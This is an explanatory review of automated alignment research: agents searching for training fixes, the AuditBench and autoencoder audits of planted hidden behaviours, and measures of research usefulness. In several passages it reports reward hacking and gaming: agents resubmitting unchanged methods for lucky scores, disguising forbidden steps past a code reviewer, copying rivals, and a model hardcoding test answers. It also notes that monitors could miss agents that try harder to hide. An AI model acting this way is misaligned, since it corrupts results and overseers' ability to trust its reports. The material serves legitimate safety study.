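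For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours each. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code for violations.

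Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark *b*, the study reports how much of the distance to a perfect score the method covered:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. Results of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. If the third benchmark does not improve, the overall score is zero, however good the other two results are. This stops an agent from scoring well by improving on one easy benchmark and ignoring the rest.

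Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. In the deception case, the model would state a fact correctly when asked plainly but contradict it under pressure, for example after a user offered a tip for a more welcome answer. The winning method trained the model to give its own unpressured answer in both situations. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so the model had to attend to the statement's truth and could not succeed by contradicting everything.

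### What the tests show about the methods

The improvements generalized fairly well. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held when the team applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and audits with Petri showed better behaviour on almost every failure.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the team scored agents on only one benchmark for prompt injection (the hidden-instruction problem), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two related ones. The negative figure means the model did worse on that benchmark than before training.

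High scores also overstated how much the last part of the search achieved. The team audited four methods from different places on the leaderboard for deception, on a scale where 10 is worst. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard 8.1, one from the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Climbing from the middle to the top brought no measurable improvement on the audit. The pattern was much the same for prompt injection, where almost all of the improvement came in the first half of the climb. The team audited only four methods for each type of failure, which is too few to explain the pattern.

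The methods also made the model worse at following instructions, which the study's pass mark mostly hid. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the fall was between 9.5 and 12 points, which a company would notice in a product.

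A longer experiment on larger models showed a related trade-off. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the team rejected it because it made the model start refusing harmless requests. Of the 73 methods the team rejected in that run, 69 had this fault.

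Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged entry reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The monitors read the agents' reasoning, where the agents tended to state their intentions openly. An agent that made more effort to avoid detection could be much harder to catch.

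### Comparisons with human researchers

Both studies report that agents beat people, but the people were doing a different job in each.

| | Weak-to-strong study (April) | Ten-failure study (August) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two of the study's authors | 28 safety researchers |
| Their task | Tune four published methods | Propose a new method in writing |
| Time allowed | Seven days | Up to eight hours per idea |
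| Could they learn from results? | Yes | No |
| Agents | Nine, for 800 hours in total | Five per failure, for up to 48 hours each |

In April, the two researchers could run experiments, but they were adjusting existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers each worked eight hours a day for the full week, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The result shows that $18,000 spent on agents bought more progress on this problem than two people made in a week, but not what the same two people would have achieved with 800 hours and a free choice of method.

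The August comparison involved more people but gave each of them less to work with. The 28 researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented and tested each idea, but the researchers never saw the results and could not revise their ideas. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average and finished ahead on all seven failures.

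Iteration was the agents' main advantage. The human researchers could not look at their last result, and by the argument that opened this section, that takes away most of what makes research work. They were in something like the position of Gwern's tools. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have come out high by luck. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the first number averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. The agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human one. Both methods were variations on training the model on its own honest answers.

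*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* proposes a division of labour rather than a direct contest, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent used about $4 of model time an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a laboratory can afford to test many of an agent's ideas even if most are poor.

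### What to leave to the agents

Agents may do better research when they can choose what to do next. While developing their system, Wen and colleagues first gave agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a small test, train fully, analyse the results and repeat. The agents did worse with this workflow than with none. When an idea rested on a doubtful assumption, agents following the workflow still went on to full training. Without it, they tended to test the assumption first in an experiment that used little compute, and trained fully only if it held up. These observations come from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale, so they are suggestive at best.

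The August study instead restricted which training methods the agents could use. On flattery, agents that could use any method closed 26.4% of the gap. A second group could use only supervised fine-tuning, on any data they chose to construct, and never closed more than 4.5%. A third group could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, which raised the figure to 18.7%. Each version ran only once, but the differences are large. An assistant that could only prepare data would have missed most of the available improvement.

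It is less clear whether people should choose the general direction. In April, assigning each agent a different starting area helped a lot. Agents without one soon converged on a few approaches, mainly variations on training a model on its own outputs, and finished with a PGR just under three times the human baseline. In August, the team compared 30 runs that each began from one researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose for themselves, and the two groups performed about equally well. Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas did not help either. Their work was more varied at first, but this extra variety was gone after about 20 methods.

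Two differences may reconcile these findings. In August, even the agents that weren't given an idea had read a survey of the literature before they began, which may have given them the variety of starting points that the undirected agents lacked in April. The August ideas were also detailed proposals, while the April directions were vague, and detail may itself be a drawback. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress than with vague directions, partly because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice.

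Human input made much more difference in a study where the agents had to build the measure themselves. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running one of Meta's models to create a difficult but fair benchmark of AI research skills, which it could revise ten times. In one version, the benchmark tested whether a model could tell if a paper's authors had answered a reviewer's criticism. Claude Opus 5, which played no part in the design, scored 83.1 out of 100 when a person had described the aim in one sentence, and 65.9 when a person had written a detailed specification and supplied source material. An agent working alone chose a different subject, and its benchmark was far too easy to be useful, since Opus 5 scored 98.

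Li and colleagues ran the unaided version only once, and the detailed version included better materials as well as better instructions. On a second subject, detailed guidance lowered Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4. Still, the contrast with August makes sense, because once a good set of benchmarks exists, an agent can test which methods work, and a human suggestion saves it little work. While the benchmark is still being designed, a low score can mean that the questions are hard or that they are broken, and the agent needs some other source of judgement to tell which.

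### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

The August study includes a small trial of the central step in OpenAI's plan, in which a model helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some initial alignment training but little of what Anthropic normally does afterwards. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set contained around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on audits of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

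This is an impressive result for two and a half days of automated work, but it does not demonstrate the whole plan. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. It could write training data but not devise new training methods. The audit score also guided it throughout, while Anthropic's production training has to deal with many problems outside these ten. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive the heavy reinforcement learning that may come later.

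The team also worries that when repeating this with each new generation, alignment research might fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is often quicker. These agents could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, so a single test could take days too.

### Agents with a poor score, or none

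The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has run a similar system on its own problems. Its 2026 account, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes groups of four to six Claude agents that worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings per run. In the simplest case, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts. The score rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well, but a closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's and another had used more than ten submissions on near-duplicates to try for a lucky score.

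In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later fine-tuning. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, which made the score useless as a guide. They then designed harder tests for themselves and used those to develop methods that worked. When the team repeated the run, the agents did much the same. Arcadia interprets this to mean that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise their score.

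The opposite happened when the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post and a language model graded it. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed, because the agents had noticed that the grades varied at random and were resubmitting the same text until it scored well. Telling them to do better research had little effect, perhaps because their original instructions were to maximise the score. One agent did start collecting real data after a restart cleared its memory of the contest, but it went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

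These are only three cases, and the team relied partly on the agents' own accounts of what they were doing, which could have been lies. But one reader described the same habit in an unrelated project. Claude Fable had 20 attempts to improve an image-processing program and was clearly told that only the score on a hidden test set mattered. It spent the last 13 attempts trying different random starting points to improve its visible score.

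Researchers can avoid relying on a flawed score by asking experts to judge the finished work. Bowkis and colleagues had suggested testing agents on research projects that people had already completed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a version of this idea in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 one question each, taken from the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model time and separate funds for computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

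The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

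The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. Neither question was specifically about alignment. But the failures came in the part of research that the argument for agents depends on. These agents could choose any experiment, and they had the time and money to change course. In the April study, each agent could see from a number within hours that an idea had failed, whereas here the agents had to recognise failure unaided.

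Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same problems, so a poor choice of model or scaffold is unlikely to explain them. They plan to run the test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

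## Whether specialised tools improve a general agent

The agents described so far did well when they had a reliable score to guide them and badly when they had to judge their own work. A specialised tool might help by giving an agent evidence that it could not gather alone. Auditing is a good way to test this, because researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and count how often an agent finds it with and without the tool. So far, tools that help an agent ask more varied questions have worked well on many targets, while tools that read a model's internal states have worked much less consistently.

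### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026. It covers 14 behaviours, some of which appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others need the right topic. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using two methods:

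- In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The team then told the model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked about their behaviour, which would have made the audit too easy, so the team trained them not to confess, again using two methods. With supervised fine-tuning, a model imitated answers from which another model had removed the confession. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made the model more secretive. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

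The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and add to its instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an auditor with ten suspicions still has to find out which one is true. The team ran this 16 times for each target in each configuration, or 896 times per configuration.

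### What helped the investigator

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the target model out of its usual role. In text completion, the target continues raw text without conversation formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it has to begin its answer with words the investigator chose. These tools didn't help when the investigator used them directly, but they did when a second general model wrote the inputs. This helper, which the investigator could give a hint, wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, and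 the investigator read all of the target's responses.

User sampling, for example, exposed the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the behaviour with chat alone.

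The helper was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gain of up to 22.5 percentage points came from organising the same model's work differently rather than from a more capable model. Part of the gain may also have come from volume, because one call could return 100 short responses that did not count towards the investigator's 25,000 tokens.

Results varied widely between groups of target models. Text completion with the helper, the best tool overall, found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models when they were hidden by supervised fine-tuning, and 82.6% when they were hidden by KTO. Because the four groups of models are equal in size, its overall figure of 58.0% implies only about 31% for the transcript-trained half. A model that has learned its behaviour from documents is presumably more likely to reveal it when asked to write documents, so the tool suited the way the researchers had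 planted the behaviour in those models. On transcript-trained models with behaviours hidden by KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

Five of the tools worked on the target's internals. They included activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into components that researchers can label with a concept. On document-trained models hidden by supervised fine-tuning, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding transcript-trained models, and they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models hidden by KTO.

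In some cases, the tools helped much more than they did on average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in the document-trained version once in 16 runs with chat alone, eight times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle. It succeeded 15 times each with text completion and prefilling with the helper, so even in this case it did not need to see inside the model.

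### The tool-to-agent gap

Before running the full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues asked one model to guess the behaviour from the tools' outputs alone, and asked another model that already knew it whether individual outputs pointed towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the investigator. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and suggests three causes.

One problem is that investigators underused their tools. Those with the plain version of text completion did not use it at all in two-thirds of their runs. Those with prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have produced anyway.

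Another problem is noise. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the target's activations that should make it more candid, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. Petri's summaries caused a similar problem. Its standard scenarios concentrate on high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who had read the summaries asked the target only about a third as many questions as those with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Compared with investigators who had chat alone, they more often found a model that gives in to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but less often found one that withholds information to protect animals (37, compared with 60).

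The third cause is that investigators fail to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed components related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue. The investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was copying the test answers.

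The helper model mainly solves underuse, because it writes the varied inputs that the investigator would not. A better investigator might reduce all three problems. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve.

### Stronger investigators

Anthropic tested a more capable investigator with a newer tool in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short written explanation *z*. The other, the reconstructor *R*, tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error, and the researchers measure success as

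$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Unlike an activation oracle, this tool needs no dataset of questions with known answers, so researchers can use it before they know what to ask.

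The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of exploiting errors in reward models. Researchers had planted the aim partly through invented papers about those errors. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find both the aim and the odd habits it caused, such as putting chocolate in recipes. With the autoencoder, it could identify the aim without searching any training data, which the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of investigators that could search all the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any configuration.

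The grading may have favoured the new tool somewhat, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the original grading undervalued. The autoencoder also began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained traces of the invented papers. A developer auditing its own model could start from a copy too. However, the result comes from a single target, and the tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the investigator found.

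Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger investigator than Haiku, but extra access made it less effective, much as the Petri summaries had done for Haiku. When Sonnet could search only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented papers almost at once, so the autoencoder added nothing. When it could also search the later training data, it did worse because it wrongly assumed that the fault had arisen there and spent most of its time searching that data.

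### Behaviours that nobody planted

These experiments all used planted behaviours, which tend to leave unusual traces. If a model has a secret word, for instance, an investigator can search the activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. An ordinary model's mistake may leave no comparable trace.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied naturally occurring behaviours. (Adam Karvonen also led the original work on activation oracles.) In their method, a general model reads 30 responses to the same prompt and flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt and collects new responses until it finds a likely cause.

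In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Given 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

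The team used thousands of such experiments to test the tools. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of two target models. The team got the same result with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the investigator, and again after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. A weak investigator is therefore unlikely to explain why the tools didn't help.

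Opus changed its predictions in response to the tools' outputs, but the outputs misled it often enough to cancel out the benefit. They usually described both the feature in the prompt and the resulting behaviour without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Opus could already see the feature and the behaviour in the transcript, so the tools gave it little new information.

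This is the strongest evidence against the idea that tools for reading a model's internals will help a capable agent in general. It applies most directly to behaviours caused by something in the prompt. The team also had to stop Opus from editing the prompt, since that would have revealed the answer. A real investigator could make such edits, and a complete investigation by an Opus agent costs only $1 to $2.

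Reading a model's internals has still helped people investigate behaviours that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder and found that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, in one case before the message mentioned vodka. This made them suspect faulty training data, and they confirmed it by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. An unreliable tool is well suited to suggesting ideas that researchers can check against data, but one success doesn't show how often the tool wastes an investigator's time.

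### How planting a behaviour affects the results

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined how the method used to plant a behaviour in a model changes which tools seem to work. They took 80 small models that another team had trained to follow hidden rules, such as one for when to buy a car. That training had made the models worse at conversation and made their written reasoning look unnatural. The researchers planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another.

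They then measured how well an agent could recover the rules using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. Results with the lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Crude planting can therefore make a tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model. It can also make a tool look better, since training on invented documents left traces in the activations that made the planted behaviour easy to identify.

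Introspection adapters, which make a model describe its own learned behaviours, worked less well when the behaviour was present before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. The model described them correctly in 22% and 26% of its answers when the researchers planted them after training the adapter, but in 8% and 10% when they were there from the start. A developer looking for habits that its model has always had is closer to the second situation.

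Methods that only question the target can also miss well-hidden planted behaviours. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that secretly favour one party, but only under narrow conditions. Petri's scores barely distinguished these models from ordinary ones, and the loyal behaviour did not appear in its conversations. Other questioning techniques did only modestly better, even when the auditor knew whom the model favoured. A helper that writes 100 varied prompts will find such a loyalty only if one of them happens to trigger it.

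### Specialists against general models

An activation oracle is useful to an agent only if it reveals more than the agent could learn by reading the same text. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) made this comparison on safety-related tasks in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They asked an oracle why a reasoning model was about to backtrack at around 2,300 points in its work on arithmetic problems. About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. For roughly half of those, a language model could give the right answer from the preceding text alone.

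The oracle also often failed to distinguish between situations in which the target model wrote the same text. The team collected 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the target had written both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary number. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same classification in both situations, and it never identified what was missing.

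A test on political censorship shows how easily a specialised tool can appear to read another model's internals. Qwen models often refuse to discuss events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or give false answers, despite having learned about them. The oracle could state the facts a Qwen model was withholding, but an ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well, and sometimes better. The oracle revealed even more without the activations than with them. It was fine-tuned from a copy of Qwen, so it already contained the facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened the censorship.

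Bauer and colleagues think that some tests underestimate oracles. When they asked whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But 83% of the time, it gave "Yes" a higher probability in a case of flattery than in a case without it. An agent that saw only the oracle's answers would miss this, so part of the tool-to-agent gap may come from how a tool presents its results. The oracle also did better on a task about changes of mind when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of one, with its average score rising from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5. This was higher than Qwen3-8B's score from reading the full text, but the agents that would do an audit in practice are far better readers than Qwen3-8B.

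Specialised training has produced better results when the job is to predict behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on the results of their prompt edits. Each learned to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour. On new cases, both scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The smaller model's result is impressive because it is far cheaper to run than Opus.

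However, Opus had run the experiments that produced the smaller model's training data, so the smaller model may have learned partly by imitating Opus. The larger model investigated itself and did about equally well. The models also showed no sign of special insight into themselves. When the team trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the results from another, it predicted the other model's behaviour as well as that model itself did. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so although they helped weak models predict the target's behaviour, they misled strong ones.

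CriticGPT outperformed the ChatGPT models of 2024 at critique, but general models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence of how a specialist critic would compare with a leading model now.

Introspection adapters are the strongest candidate for a specialised tool that beats general methods at eliciting hidden behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues reported that the adapters scored 59% on AuditBench, compared with 44% for the best earlier tool that reads internals and 53% for the best earlier tool of any kind, text completion with a helper. That 53% rose to 58.0% after Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the training data for the KTO models, retrained them and repeated all their experiments. The adapters' lead over other tools that use internals looks substantial, but their lead over text completion with a helper is uncertain.

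### Reading what the text leaves out

Specialised tools have their clearest advantage when the relevant information does not appear in the text. Jakkli and colleagues altered a model's activations to make it talk like a pirate. When the alteration was weak, the model's writing was almost unchanged, and a language model reading it did not detect the difference, but the oracle did.

A more important use is to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested, since it may behave better if it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and checked whether the autoencoder's explanations mentioned a test. In seven of 16 evaluations, they found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of responses, though the model never expressed any. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.

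Nobody can check these readings directly, because the model's suspicion is not observable. The researchers made the tests more realistic, which should lower suspicion, and found that the measured rate fell or stayed the same. The rate also rose and fell as expected when they altered the model's activations to make it more or less aware of being tested. This is reasonable evidence that the tool measures something real, though the percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how suspicious a model is. In the one test where the model often voiced its suspicions, the autoencoder detected fewer of them than a reader of the text would have.

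Getting this information takes computing power and time to check false leads. A natural language autoencoder requires two more large networks for each target model, and it regularly invents details. Its makers advise paying attention to general themes and to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Tools that work on internals also need access to the target's weights or activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. A helper model that writes prompts needs no training, although text completion and prefilling require more control over the target's input than an ordinary chat window allows.

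## How assistants are tested for usefulness

The auditing experiments counted how often an agent found a hidden behaviour. Someone choosing a tool for a research team wants to know how much more good research the team will do with it, which is much harder to measure. A direct test would require the same team to do the same project twice, once with the tool and once without, with no memory of the first attempt. Researchers use substitutes for this test, each of which makes some kinds of tool look better than others.

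### From one step to a whole project

Many tests cover only one step of research. If a step takes up a share *p* of a project and a tool makes it *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a project is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, those four weeks shrink to 0.4 and the project takes 6.4 weeks, so it is only about 1.6 times faster. Instant coding would make it only 1.67 times faster. A tool that doubled the speed of everything except coding would cut the project to seven weeks, which is nearly as good as the tenfold speedup in coding.

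The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same kind of project, but people who can get code with little effort run more experiments and build things they would once have skipped. Some of this extra work is valuable and some isn't, which complicates several of the measures below.

### Tests with known answers

The simplest approach is to give a tool problems whose answers the testers already know. For example, testers can plant bugs or hidden behaviours and check whether the tool finds them. The weak-to-strong study also relied on known answers to measure the performance gap recovered. These tests are easy to repeat and allow fair comparisons, but they tend to make single-task tools look more useful than they are, because the makers can train a tool on the kind of problem in the test.

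An assistant that scores well may still be of little use in practice. In AuditBench, some tools produced good evidence that the investigating agent failed to use. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, found that many solutions that pass the benchmark's tests would not be merged into the project (*Progress Report*, 2026).

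### Benchmarks of whole research tasks

Other benchmarks test whether an agent can complete a larger piece of work. In CORE-Bench, the agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun the code and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Replication is useful in alignment research, where early results often turn out to be fragile. But the agent doesn't have to choose the question, design the experiment or decide what the result means.

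METR's time horizon puts tasks of many sizes on one scale. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. The method fits a curve that can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds on half of the 27-hour tasks. If β is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 90% of the time on tasks of three hours. A researcher who needs reliable work should therefore expect to delegate much shorter jobs than the headline number suggests.

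The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Changing the tasks and the testing software raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Within weeks, METR described the larger set as nearly saturated.

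METR's next update added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that testing a model that can do several days of work requires tasks of that length, and somebody has to pay people to do them for comparison.

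Benchmarks like these favour general agents. The agent starts with a complete description of the task, works alone and gets a score from a program or a fixed set of criteria. A critic or an activation oracle can take part only as one of the agent's tools. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models on work that a program can check, so models may improve faster at such tasks than at the rest of research.

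### Randomised trials

A trial can measure how much a tool helps the person using it. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

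The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
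| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change for the ten returning developers is large, but both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the later figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

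Suppose every task takes ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for half of the tasks and has no effect on the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers hold back from the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be about 17%.

Developers who used agents could not easily say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. Some produced more tests or documentation when they had AI, which is not captured by a measure of time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some of the people who most disliked working without AI from taking part. It now calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the gain and is considering other designs, including shorter and more intensive experiments.

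These trials suit an assistant that helps one person with one clearly defined task at a time. They underestimate the benefit of running several agents in parallel. They also don't measure help in choosing what to do, because the developers list their tasks before the random assignment. If a researcher abandoned a bad experiment because of a tool's advice and saved a month, the trial would not record the time saved.

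### Open-ended work graded by experts

There is no answer key for choosing and interpreting experiments, so experts have to judge the results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argued that relying on complex benchmarks to predict automation is fundamentally flawed, even when hundreds of experts helped build them. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, instead tried to automate his own job with AI models, which failed every task.

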